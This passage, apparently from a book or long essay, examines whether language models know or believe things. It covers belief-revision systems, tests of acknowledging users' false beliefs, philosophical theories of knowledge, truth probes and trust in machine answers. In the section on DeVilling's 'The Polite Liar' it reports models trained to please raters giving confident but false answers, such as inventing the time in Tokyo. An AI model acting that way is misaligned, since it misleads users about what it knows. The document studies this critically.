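A language model could use the same reasoning, with similar limits. If France and Spain had gone to war in 1995, many texts would mention it, so a model that recalls no such war has good reason to conclude there was none. The inference fails for a village cooperative, because few texts would mention it even if it existed. It can also fail for a well-documented fact, because the model may have stored the fact without being able to recall it. For such a model, failing to recall something is therefore weaker evidence than Moore's second premise requires.

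Moore's project also treated ignorance as something a program could plan to remedy, whereas nearly all planning programs of the time assumed complete knowledge of the situation. To phone Smith, for example, an agent needs Smith's number as well as a working telephone. If a program can represent that it lacks the number, it can add looking it up to its plan.

### Keeping the reasons

A program that draws conclusions from assumptions must be able to withdraw those conclusions when an assumption turns out to be false. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes programs that record the reason for each belief. These records show which beliefs depend on which, so the program can update its beliefs without working everything out again.

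Suppose a program plans the dinner with Anna and holds these beliefs.

| | Belief | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop is open until ten on Saturday | The sign on the door |
| 2 | The friend can shop at nine, after work | Belief 1 |
| 3 | There will be fresh food on Sunday | Belief 2 |
| 4 | The guests will have something to eat | Belief 3, or the soup in the freezer |

A neighbour then reports that the sign is out of date. The program withdraws belief 1, because the sign was the only reason for it. It looks up what depended on belief 1, finds that belief 2 has no other support, and withdraws that too. It withdraws belief 3 for the same reason. It keeps belief 4, because the soup still supports it. The program doesn't have to reconsider Anna's nut allergy, since no recorded reason connects it to the shop.

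The records also help when two beliefs contradict each other. A simpler program undoes its most recent choice and tries again, even if that choice had nothing to do with the contradiction. With 20 yes-or-no assumptions, it could in the worst case try about a million combinations (2²⁰). A truth maintenance system traces the two beliefs back to the assumptions they rest on and needs to reconsider only those. Doyle called this dependency-directed backtracking and reported that it was far faster than the traditional method.

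None of this helps the program discover that the sign is out of date. The program can withdraw belief 1 only after somebody reports the problem or it finds a contradiction.

### Adding a record to a language model

A language model keeps no record of which facts depend on which others, so new training can change one fact without changing its consequences. For example, when Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts, it usually couldn't answer questions that asked for those facts in reverse.

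A correction during a conversation is easier to use, because it becomes part of the text that the model processes. A model told that the sign is out of date may well revise the whole dinner plan, but it isn't guaranteed to. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't provide the missing record either, because the model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, whereas Cyc could display the steps it had actually used.

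The lack of a record was especially visible in earlier models. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* reports that these models' judgements changed with the surrounding text, often contradicted one another and were unreliable when a sentence contained a negation. In 2021 Nora Kassner and colleagues proposed BeliefBank, which adds an external memory to a language model. The system stores the model's yes-or-no answers, its confidence in each, and a list of constraints such as "dogs are animals". A separate program, the solver, then looks for the smallest change that would remove the conflicts.

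Suppose the model is 90 percent confident that a poodle is a dog and 60 percent confident that a poodle is not an animal. If the penalty for changing an answer equals the model's confidence in it, the penalties are 0.9 for the first answer and 0.6 for the second. The solver changes the second, as long as the penalty for breaking the constraint is more than 0.6. When a related question comes up later, the system adds the relevant stored beliefs to the prompt. In a controlled test, these two steps made the system's answers more consistent and more accurate. However, the solver can also replace a true answer with a false one. If the model is confident about a falsehood and unsure of the truth, changing the true answer carries the smaller penalty.

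BeliefBank relied on constraints from outside the model. In REFLEX, a 2023 successor, the model itself generates statements that would support or contradict an answer, and a solver again resolves the conflicts. A user can follow the chain of support for an answer, much as in a truth maintenance system. But the chain doesn't record why the model gave its original answers, and changing an entry in the memory doesn't change the model's weights.

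### Acknowledging a false belief

An assistant also has to keep track of its user's beliefs, which may be false. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions that puts 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into 13 types of question.

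In one type of test question, a user states a belief and then asks the model whether they hold it. An example in *Belief in the Machine*, by Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, uses the belief that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes, because a belief doesn't have to be true. GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2 percent of true beliefs but only 64.4 percent of false ones. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason, scored over 90 percent on true beliefs but 14.4 percent on false ones.

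Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives averages for models released before GPT-4o, in May 2024, and for GPT-4o and later models.

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Reduction for false beliefs, "I believe that …" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Reduction for false beliefs, "Mary believes that …" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

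The last row is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that models can't account for a person believing something false. The newer models had almost no trouble when Mary held the false belief, but they did when the user held it.

Suzgun and colleagues noted that the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. James Zou, who helped lead the study, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 percent of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an outside expert, calls this a "premature fact check".

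### Were the models correcting the speaker?

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this explanation on ten models with downloadable weights. They repeated KaBLE's question about the user's belief and added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. Without an instruction, the models acknowledged 48.3 percent of false beliefs, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Requiring fact-checking lowered the rate to 37.2 percent, and forbidding it raised the rate to 80.7 percent.

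The table shows results for "believe" from six of the models. Qwen 3.5 dates from 2026, and the others are older.

| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |

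The problem persisted in some models from 2026, though it was small or absent in some older ones. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

The models' written reasoning supports the same explanation. In one case, a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B replied that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and answered no. On false claims, the models were right in 25.1 percent of the responses where they mainly checked the facts, compared with 75.8 percent of the rest.

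The most telling evidence comes from prompts in which users said "I seriously doubt that …" and asked whether they doubted it. The models did about 14 points worse on true claims than on false ones, reversing the usual gap. A model that judges whether the user's attitude is correct would make exactly this error, because doubting a true claim is a mistake. The largest gap in the usual direction, 50 points, was for "I vaguely remember that …". That gap is somewhat understandable, because a person arguably can't remember something that never happened, just as nobody can know something false.

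Even so, the instruction that forbade fact-checking was a strong hint. It also told the model to answer about the user's stated belief, so some of the improvement may come from clarifying the question. And since the right answer is always yes, a program that said yes whenever a question repeated the previous sentence would get a perfect score. High scores on this task therefore don't show that a model understands belief. Questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which Nguyen and Salim suggest for future work, would be a better test.

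This explanation also does not excuse the wrong answers. A friend who wanted to correct Zou would say that he does believe the 10 percent figure and is mistaken. KaBLE's three options do not include that reply, so a model that tends to correct users may choose "no" as the closest option. In ordinary use, it can both acknowledge the belief and correct it. An assistant taking notes for a doctor needs to at least acknowledge the belief, because a patient's false belief about an illness may be important to the treatment.

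### Newer tests of belief

AI models have clearly improved on tests about other people's beliefs. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used stories in which a character thinks an object is in a blue container when it is in a red one. GPT-5 put the chance that the character would look in the blue container at about 100 percent in every version. GPT-4o averaged 43 percent in one version and about 77 percent in others. Longer conversations are harder, as in the FANToM test, where some participants leave a conversation partway through and miss new information. According to *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, newer models have improved substantially on FANToM but still do worse than people.

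In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested first-person belief with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Asserting something normally presents the speaker as believing it, which the second half of the sentence contradicts. Robert Moore had cited the same puzzle to show why reasoning about one's own beliefs needs a special logic.

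The researchers gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences of this kind from a speaker named Robin. Nearly all the models rated them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than plain contradictions, as people do. The researchers then had Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and add her own comment. Reading aloud doesn't commit her to believing the words, so the oddness should disappear. When the models reasoned before answering, this change raised their acceptance of the sentences by an average of 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for ordinary sentences. The models were therefore responding to what Robin was doing and not just to the form of her words.

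Zheng and colleagues still doubt that the models worked this out by considering Robin's state of mind. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their reasoning, so they seem to have recalled the puzzle from their training. The models also answered differently as speakers and as listeners. When playing a speaker who believed it was dry despite evidence of rain, they would say only that it wasn't raining. When playing the listener, they accepted that such a speaker might say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a rule that speakers must follow. The difference between the two roles is weaker evidence for this than the models' apparent recall of the puzzle, because a listener can reasonably expect other people to say things it would not say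 itself.

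## Does a language model know or believe anything?

Today's models know a great many facts by some definitions of knowledge, but may know none by others. Philosophers disagreed about what knowledge is long before language models existed. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), the current debate over whether models have human-like abilities or only match shallow patterns stems from deeper disagreements about language and cognition. Tests such as WikiProfile avoid the issue by counting a fact as known if the model answers questions about it correctly, however it produced the answers.

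On the traditional definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it and they are justified in believing it. The last condition rules out lucky guesses.

### True by luck

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief can still be true by luck. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but he doesn't know it.

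A language model can be right by luck in the same way. Suppose a model's training data ends in January, when Ms Berg is prime minister of her country. In March she loses an election to Mr Lund, but his government collapses in September and she returns to office. In October a user asks who the prime minister is, and the model answers "Berg" without searching the web. The answer is true, and if a model can have justified beliefs at all, this one looks justified, because it comes from thousands of accurate news reports. But the model would have given the same answer in June, when it would have been false.

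A model's answer can be justified and still true by luck, even if justification requires looking up anything that may have changed. Suppose the model searched and found an official government page that nobody had updated since January. Relying on that page would be reasonable, but the answer would still be true by luck. An examiner who asked the question only in October would mark the answer right whether or not the model had searched.

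Most philosophers accept that Smith lacked knowledge, but they disagree about what was missing. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. This suits machines because the believer need not be able to give reasons. A model would only need a process that produces right answers most of the time.

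Reliabilism doesn't settle which process counts. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, recalls popular facts more reliably than obscure ones. When it names the bassist of an obscure Glasgow band, the process could be recalling facts, recalling obscure facts or recalling facts about Scottish music, and each has its own success rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the generality problem, and it arises for people too.

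A process that is usually reliable can also be right by luck, as in the case of Ms Berg. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that to count as knowledge, a belief must instead track the truth, meaning roughly that the person would not have held it if it were false. The model's answer about Berg fails this condition, since it would have named her even if Lund had stayed in office. Its answer about Dante's birthplace probably meets the condition. If Dante had been born in Siena, the books would presumably have recorded that, and the model would have learned "Siena".

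Virtue epistemologists hold that a person knows something only if they reach the truth because of their own intellectual ability or character. Ernest Sosa compares knowing to archery. If one gust of wind blows an arrow off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. The model that names Berg has a real ability to recall news reports, but her return to office made its answer true. Linda Zagzebski also requires the person to be motivated by a desire for truth, and such a motive is much harder to attribute to a model than an ability is.

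Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge is a basic mental state that can't be broken down into belief plus something else, and that belief is best understood in terms of knowledge. His view therefore gives engineers no list of conditions to check in a model. But he also argues that knowledge explains some behaviour better than true belief does. In his example, a burglar searches a house all night because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had held the same true belief only because someone had falsely told him the diamond was under the bed, he would have looked there, found nothing and left.

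The same difference could show up in a conversation if the user objects that Berg lost the election in March. A model that had learned of her return could accept this and still keep its answer. The model in the example has no information connecting the two facts, so it would have to deny that she lost or give up a true answer.

### Five definitions and a platypus

Engineers have mostly used a much simpler standard. Since 2019, many have counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is …". In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues object that a model may give "Berlin" for one wording and "Hamburg" for another. They adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, then asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating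 of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" a rating of 1 or 2.

| Definition | What a model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Confidence in the fact and in everything that follows from it, and no belief that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Confidence in the fact and a rationale for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
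| Knowledge as basic | The fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | Confidence that comes only from aiming at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | Probable belief in the fact and its relevant consequences, which are probably true | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Fierro's group tried some of these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but it answered no when asked whether mammals lay eggs. If no mammal lays eggs and platypuses do, platypuses can't be mammals, so by the first definition the model doesn't know that they are.

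By the second definition, the same model does. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, it listed the features of mammals and explained that platypuses are mammals despite lacking one of the usual features. It also meets the fifth definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always true and so rarely leads to a false prediction.

The negative verdict seems too harsh. In ordinary speech, "mammals don't lay eggs" allows for exceptions, as "birds fly" does, and Cyc stored most of its common sense in this form. Many people who know what a platypus is would give the same four answers. The first definition also requires belief in everything that follows from a fact, which nobody can manage, and Hintikka's logic of knowledge has the same flaw.

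The positive verdict under the second definition is too generous. A correct explanation shows that a justification exists, but it doesn't show that the justification influenced the original answer. A pupil who guesses an answer and later works out why it is right had no justification when she guessed.

Fierro and colleagues also credit several of the definitions to philosophers whose views fit them poorly. They attribute justified true belief to Nozick and describe Gettier's paper as a challenge to him. But Nozick published his theory 18 years after Gettier's paper, and it replaced justification with the requirement that a belief track the truth. They present Williamson as a relativist for whom truth depends on the agent, whereas Williamson holds that nobody can know something false. The "knowledge bank" definition they credit to him owes more to Jerry Fodor's picture of the mind as a set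 of boxes, so the 84 percent of the philosophers who rejected it were not rejecting Williamson's view. J. L. Austin, whom they credit with the definition based on prediction, is better known for comparing "I know" to "I promise", because a speaker who says either gives other people their word.

The survey had 105 respondents, of whom about 53 considered themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists. The table shows their answers to two questions about language models. The remaining respondents were undecided or gave no clear answer.

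| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The philosophers were clearly more sceptical, but the computer scientists were split almost evenly on the first question, with 34 percent (about 13 of 38 people) on one side and 31 percent (about 12) on the other. The paper appeared in October 2024, so the answers concern models that are now at least two years old.

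Fierro and colleagues suggest that philosophers and computer scientists disagree about models because they use slightly different definitions. This can explain only part of the disagreement, because similar shares of both groups accepted the virtue definition, and the computer scientists favored justification somewhat more than the philosophers did. The groups may also differ on whether models have virtues or justifications. Only 22 percent of the philosophers denied that non-human entities, which could include animals, can know things, so the philosophers' doubts about models were not doubts about non-humans in general.

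A less demanding kind of knowledge may suit models better. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that they can acquire tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, a speaker has tacit knowledge of a rule if one internal state causes all the behaviour that fits the rule, even if the speaker can't put the rule into words. A phrase book could contain the same correct sentences, but only as separate entries. For a model, the question is whether one internal state causes all its answers about the capital of France, or a different state causes the answer to each wording.

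### What would a belief inside a model look like?

Most of these definitions require belief, which is hard to establish in a machine. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting the person choose one and paying them a dollar if it happens. This works because people want the dollar. A model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether a model would want it.

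*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking inside the model to see whether it represents statements as true or false and uses those representations when it produces text. The paper sets four conditions for calling such a representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the marks should mostly be right on matters where the model ought to be right, such as which country Paris is in. Otherwise they could not help explain why the model performs well. But a pattern can be accurate on test statements without representing truth, because true statements also tend to be widely accepted and easy to verify online. One research team trained probes that classified statements of common facts with over 80 percent accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added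 negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, so the probes had evidently detected something other than truth. Newer work hasn't removed this worry, since a probe that seems to detect what a model knows may only detect which questions are easy.

Coherence means that the marks should be consistent with one another and not depend on wording. A model that marks "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as true should also mark "Proust was French and Paris is in France" as true. People are not perfectly coherent either, so the condition requires only enough coherence for it to be useful to talk about belief.

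To test the coherence of beliefs that come in degrees, researchers need a number for how strongly a model believes something. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, suggest asking the model whether a statement p is the case and calculating

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

where P(assent) is the total probability of replies such as "yes" and "sure", and P(dissent) is the total for replies such as "no". Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.72 to assent, 0.08 to dissent and 0.20 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is then 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. If it is coherent, its credence that p is false should be 0.1. The measure would fail for a model that lies about what it believes.

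The Volvo bus example from the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows how badly a small model can do on a measure of this kind. When asked about each answer separately, Gemma 2 9B gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" a probability above 0.9. Only one of them makes the bus, so a coherent believer's two probabilities would add up to no more than 1. Larger and newer models are more consistent but still have gaps. In Jung and Gonen's tests, for example, Gemini 3.6 Flash often explained invented terms, although it could usually identify such terms as invented when asked directly.

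Uniformity requires the same pattern to represent truth in every subject. If it does, researchers can find the pattern using facts about cities, then use it to tell what a model believes about medicine, or about a question nobody knows the answer to. There is some evidence against uniformity. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that truth seemed to correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity for statements about cities and for negated statements about the same cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence, because better methods might reveal a more complicated pattern that works in every subject. A model could also use a different method to track truth in each subject.

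Use requires the model to rely on the pattern. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as true should recommend the umbrella. If researchers alter its internal activity so that it represents the statement as false, it should recommend something worse, perhaps the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark made similar changes on a simpler task, which caused a model to treat true statements as false and false ones as true. This is good evidence of use, but nobody has tested for use across a wide range of tasks.

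More recent tests suggest that models often have relevant information but do not use it. When Wu and colleagues asked for plans with a hidden flaw, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes noticed the problem and carried on anyway. A person who did that might still believe that slotted spoons leak, but we would wonder whether they were paying attention.

### Representing is not yet believing

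Hofweber's group sets out an argument that even a model that met all four conditions might not have beliefs. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that she is. If she believes it, however, her belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. Both states represent her as head chef, but only a belief must be true to be correct.

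Training a base model sets a different standard for its internal states, which is whether they help it predict the next word. If most of the training text repeats a popular myth, a state that represents the myth as true would help the model predict that text, so the state would meet this standard even though the myth is false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models do not generally have beliefs, even if they represent the world in detail.

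Further training can change the standard. If human raters reward a model for truthful answers, training selects its internal states partly for their contribution to truth, and those states may become beliefs. The same could be true of a model that receives images from a camera, or of one whose developers deliberately chose true text. Hofweber's group notes, as an objection to its own proposal, that raters can only reward what they think is true. The group leaves the objection unresolved and adds that philosophers ask a similar question about human perception, which may connect people only with how things appear.

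Herrmann and Levinstein warn against inferring too much from what a system was trained to do. Evolution selected people's ancestors for having offspring, not for being right about the world, yet people are often right because being right helps them survive. Similarly, a model might keep track of the truth because that helps it predict text. Hofweber's group could accept this, since its argument concerns what makes a state defective, not how often it is accurate. But if the process that shaped a mind sets the standard for its states, human beliefs would seem to be defective when they fail to help people reproduce. To avoid that conclusion, the group would have to show that evolution gave human beliefs the function of being true, and then explain why predicting mostly true text could not do the same for a model.

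### Taking the answers at face value

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think these arguments are wrong to start by looking for beliefs inside the machine. They start instead from the everyday observation that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and that anything that knows things has beliefs. Answering is also an action, they add, and actions require intentions, which require goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours, though possibly with some very unfamiliar thoughts.

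A critic may object that answering a question requires understanding language, and that ChatGPT lacks understanding. Cappelen and Dever agree that answering requires understanding, but they argue that ChatGPT must understand language because it clearly answers questions. They compare this to a murder case in which the murderer must have owned a gun and the police have a signed confession from Smith. The police should conclude that Smith owned a gun, not that he is innocent because no one has found it yet. How convincing this argument is depends on whether the evidence that ChatGPT answers questions is as strong as a confession.

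Hallucinations seem to weaken that evidence. ChatGPT once described a man crossing the English Channel on foot at low tide, but when asked, it explained that nobody could do this. Cappelen and Dever respond that people also contradict themselves and make things up. Eight-year-olds do both constantly, and no one concludes that they have no beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever argue that a strange error can often be explained without denying that the system has the ability, which is their reply to the critic who says that ChatGPT's errors are stranger than a child's. The question about the Channel assumed that somebody had walked across it, so a system with a strong tendency to give people what they ask for would have had to invent an answer. They also gave ChatGPT the puzzle about a farmer who has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river, but made the boat big enough for everything.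 ChatGPT repeated the usual solution with several trips. When they told it to read carefully and not assume that it had seen the puzzle before, it put everything in the boat at once.

Language models make some errors on tasks that people find easy, but some researchers think this may only show that conditions normal for a person are not normal for a model. People looking at the hollow side of a mask often see a face that bulges outwards, because their visual system developed in a world where faces do. Psychologists treat this as a discovery about how vision works, not as proof that people can't see.

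These replies defeat the argument that anything that hallucinates cannot have beliefs, but they do much less to show that a model has them. Hofweber's group points out that people can learn from things that know nothing, such as tracks in the snow that show which animals have passed. A chatbot is far more flexible than snow, and Cappelen and Dever rely on this flexibility to distinguish ChatGPT from ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The case for belief then depends on how flexible and consistent a model is in many situations, which researchers have to test because a few good answers can't settle it.

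Cappelen and Dever also try to explain how a model could be justified. Asked for the capital of Mongolia, ChatGPT answers "Ulaanbaatar", though the user has given it no evidence. They reject the simple idea that the model was told this in its training text, because a model at the start of training doesn't understand English and so can't be told anything. They suggest that the model's tendency to continue the text with "Ulaanbaatar" is its evidence. Similarly, a native speaker's feeling that a sentence is grammatical is a reason to think it is, even if the speaker can't state the rule. They allow that the model's tendency may be evidence only in an extended sense of the word.

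The comparison works best where the tendency is reliable. Native speakers are rarely wrong about simple sentences in their own language, and a large model is rarely wrong about capital cities. But a model can have an equally strong tendency to name a prime minister who has left office. Cappelen and Dever therefore need something like reliabilism to explain when the tendency counts as a good reason, and they then face its problem of deciding which process to assess.

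### Are models indifferent to truth?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) take a very different view in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, arguing that truth plays no part in what models do. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, unlike lying, which requires attention to the truth in order to hide it. On this view "hallucination" is a misleading word because it suggests that something has gone wrong only when the output is false, when true answers come from the same process and are also bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

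Frankfurt's definition of bullshit may require an intent that a machine cannot have. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts but "does necessarily attempt to deceive us about" what he is up to. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that the term does not apply to a system that is not an agent. Hicks and his co-authors allow for this by distinguishing two kinds of bullshit. "Soft" bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, while "hard" bullshit also involves trying to mislead people about the speaker's purpose. They argue that models clearly produce at least one kind.

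*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes how training could produce this indifference. Human raters compare pairs of responses and tend to prefer the more complete and confident one, even if the more hesitant one is more accurate. A model trained on their preferences learns to satisfy them, and truth matters only when it helps satisfy them. In an example from October 2024, a chatbot with no access to a clock told a user that it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. When the user asked if it was sure, it apologized and said that it could not know the time.

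DeVilling also argues that calibration doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 70 percent confidence and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every reply as "The answer is X", users can't tell that its confidence was only 70 percent. This is a good reason to judge models by the answers they give people and not only by their internal probabilities.

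DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth has no influence on this kind of training. Raters notice some errors, and developers also train models on problems with answers that a program can check. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini withheld many right answers, but a much larger share of the wrong ones. A model wholly indifferent to truth would have withheld both at about the same rate.

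Cappelen and Dever reply more ambitiously that training gives a model the aim of telling the truth. The people who wrote the training text were mostly trying to say true things, and training keeps the settings that reproduce such text and discards those that don't, much as evolution kept hearts that pumped blood well. Hofweber's group also derives a state's purpose from its history, but does not think it is enough for the text to be mostly true by accident. This view seems better for base models, because training rewards them for predicting a common falsehood just as it does for predicting a common truth, and so selects for agreement with the text. Cappelen and Dever's reply becomes much stronger once developers start rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones.

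### Disputes that an experiment could settle

Some of these disagreements are about words. If a base model had an internal pattern that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, they would call it belief-like, while Hofweber's group would call it a representation but not a belief. Both could still expect the same output from the model. Whether a system without intentions can "bullshit" is a similar question. Hicks and colleagues claim that their term is better for predicting what models will do, but to support this they would need a prediction that someone who prefers "hallucination" would not make.

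DeVilling's account predicts that if models learn to please raters, they will be confidently wrong mostly where raters could not easily check. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one on raters' preferences and one on verified answers, and comparing them on easy-to-check and hard-to-check questions. If the copy trained on preferences did worse only on the hard-to-check questions, the cause would be the raters' inability to verify those answers. If both copies did equally badly, DeVilling's explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

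Whether models represent truth the same way in every subject is also a question of fact. If they do, a probe trained on geography should detect false statements about drugs, and altering the pattern that represents truth should change a model's medical advice as well as its answers about cities. If each subject has its own pattern, a probe trained on one will be unreliable on others, whether or not we call the patterns beliefs.

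Cappelen and Dever's position is harder to test. If answering, believing and planning go together, a model that identifies a term as invented should not then explain what it means. Gemini 3.6 Flash often did this, but they could explain it as a lapse like those children make. They accept that some failures would count against their view, since they deny that ELIZA has a mind. Unless they say more clearly which failures those are, their view is compatible with nearly anything a capable chatbot might do.

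A lucky answer is often easy to expose with a follow-up question. The user who asked for the prime minister could ask when Ms Berg's present term began. A model that had learned of her return would answer September, but the model whose data ended in January would wrongly give the date she first took office.

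## When is a person justified in relying on a machine's answer?

A person can be justified in relying on a machine that knows nothing, as when they check a thermometer to decide what to wear. Someone relying on a language model needs a good reason to expect a correct answer to their particular question. This is usually evidence of how well the model answers similar questions, or a way to check the answer. Fluent wording provides neither, though it can make people more confident in the answer.

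### Reliance and trust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance. She argues that trusting someone means depending on their good will, and so risking betrayal. In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. They do not depend on his good will, so if he slept in one day, they might be disappointed but not betrayed.

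Mark Ryan applied this distinction to machines in *In AI We Trust* (2020). An expert group set up by the European Commission had called for "trustworthy AI", and Ryan objected that nobody can trust AI. Some accounts of trust require the trusted party to have feelings or motives, and others require it to be able to bear responsibility for what it does. AI meets neither requirement. It can satisfy an account on which trusting something just means predicting that it will perform well, but Ryan argues that this is reliance rather than trust.

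A patient who trusts her doctor relies on more than his record. She also expects him to speak up when a case is beyond him, because he cares what happens to her and has to answer for it. A chatbot may also answer that it doesn't know, but only as far as its training has led it to. To be justified in relying on its answers, users therefore need evidence about its performance or about the people who run it.

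Many engineers use "trust" for any reliance that the evidence supports, and the choice of word matters little in itself. It causes problems when a company calls a product trustworthy because it did well on tests, and customers take this to mean that somebody is looking after their interests.

### A witness or a thermometer

People often rely on witnesses and instruments, but for different reasons. Warmer air makes the mercury in a thermometer rise, and anyone can test the thermometer in melting ice and boiling water. A witness chooses her words, so she may lie, but she can also explain how she knows.

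Philosophers disagree about what a listener needs before believing a witness. David Hume thought listeners need experience of how often such reports turn out to be true. Thomas Reid thought listeners may believe what people tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, since people naturally tend to tell the truth. Richard Moran argued in 2005 that a speaker who tells someone something also assures them that it is true and takes responsibility for its truth.

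A chatbot's answer reads like testimony, but it is weak testimony by all three standards. A user seldom has the experience Hume asked for, at least on an unfamiliar subject. A model that developers trained partly to please its raters lacks the natural inclination to tell the truth that Reid described, and it can't take responsibility in Moran's sense. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller (2020) suggested the term "quasi-testimony" for machine outputs that people treat much like someone's word.

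Unlike a thermometer, which responds to the temperature around it, a model that names the capital of Mongolia from its weights isn't responding to anything in Mongolia. It produces "Ulaanbaatar" because many people wrote that. The answer is closer to hearsay from a crowd of witnesses, and outsiders usually can't find out who the witnesses were because most developers don't disclose their training data. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) similarly describes models as having no reasons of their own for what they output, but reliably passing on information that other people have already justified.

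This description fits answers about capital cities, but not every answer. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, Claude named an investment fund, and there was probably no witness behind that answer. The two kinds of answer look alike to the user. A link to a source helps because the user can rely on the source's author and treat the model as a librarian, but the user has to open the page to find out whether it supports the claim.

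### Steps that nobody can follow

A user may be unable to judge an answer by following how the model reached it. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for this problem. In a 2009 paper on computer simulation, he called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that bear on whether the result is right. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those steps.

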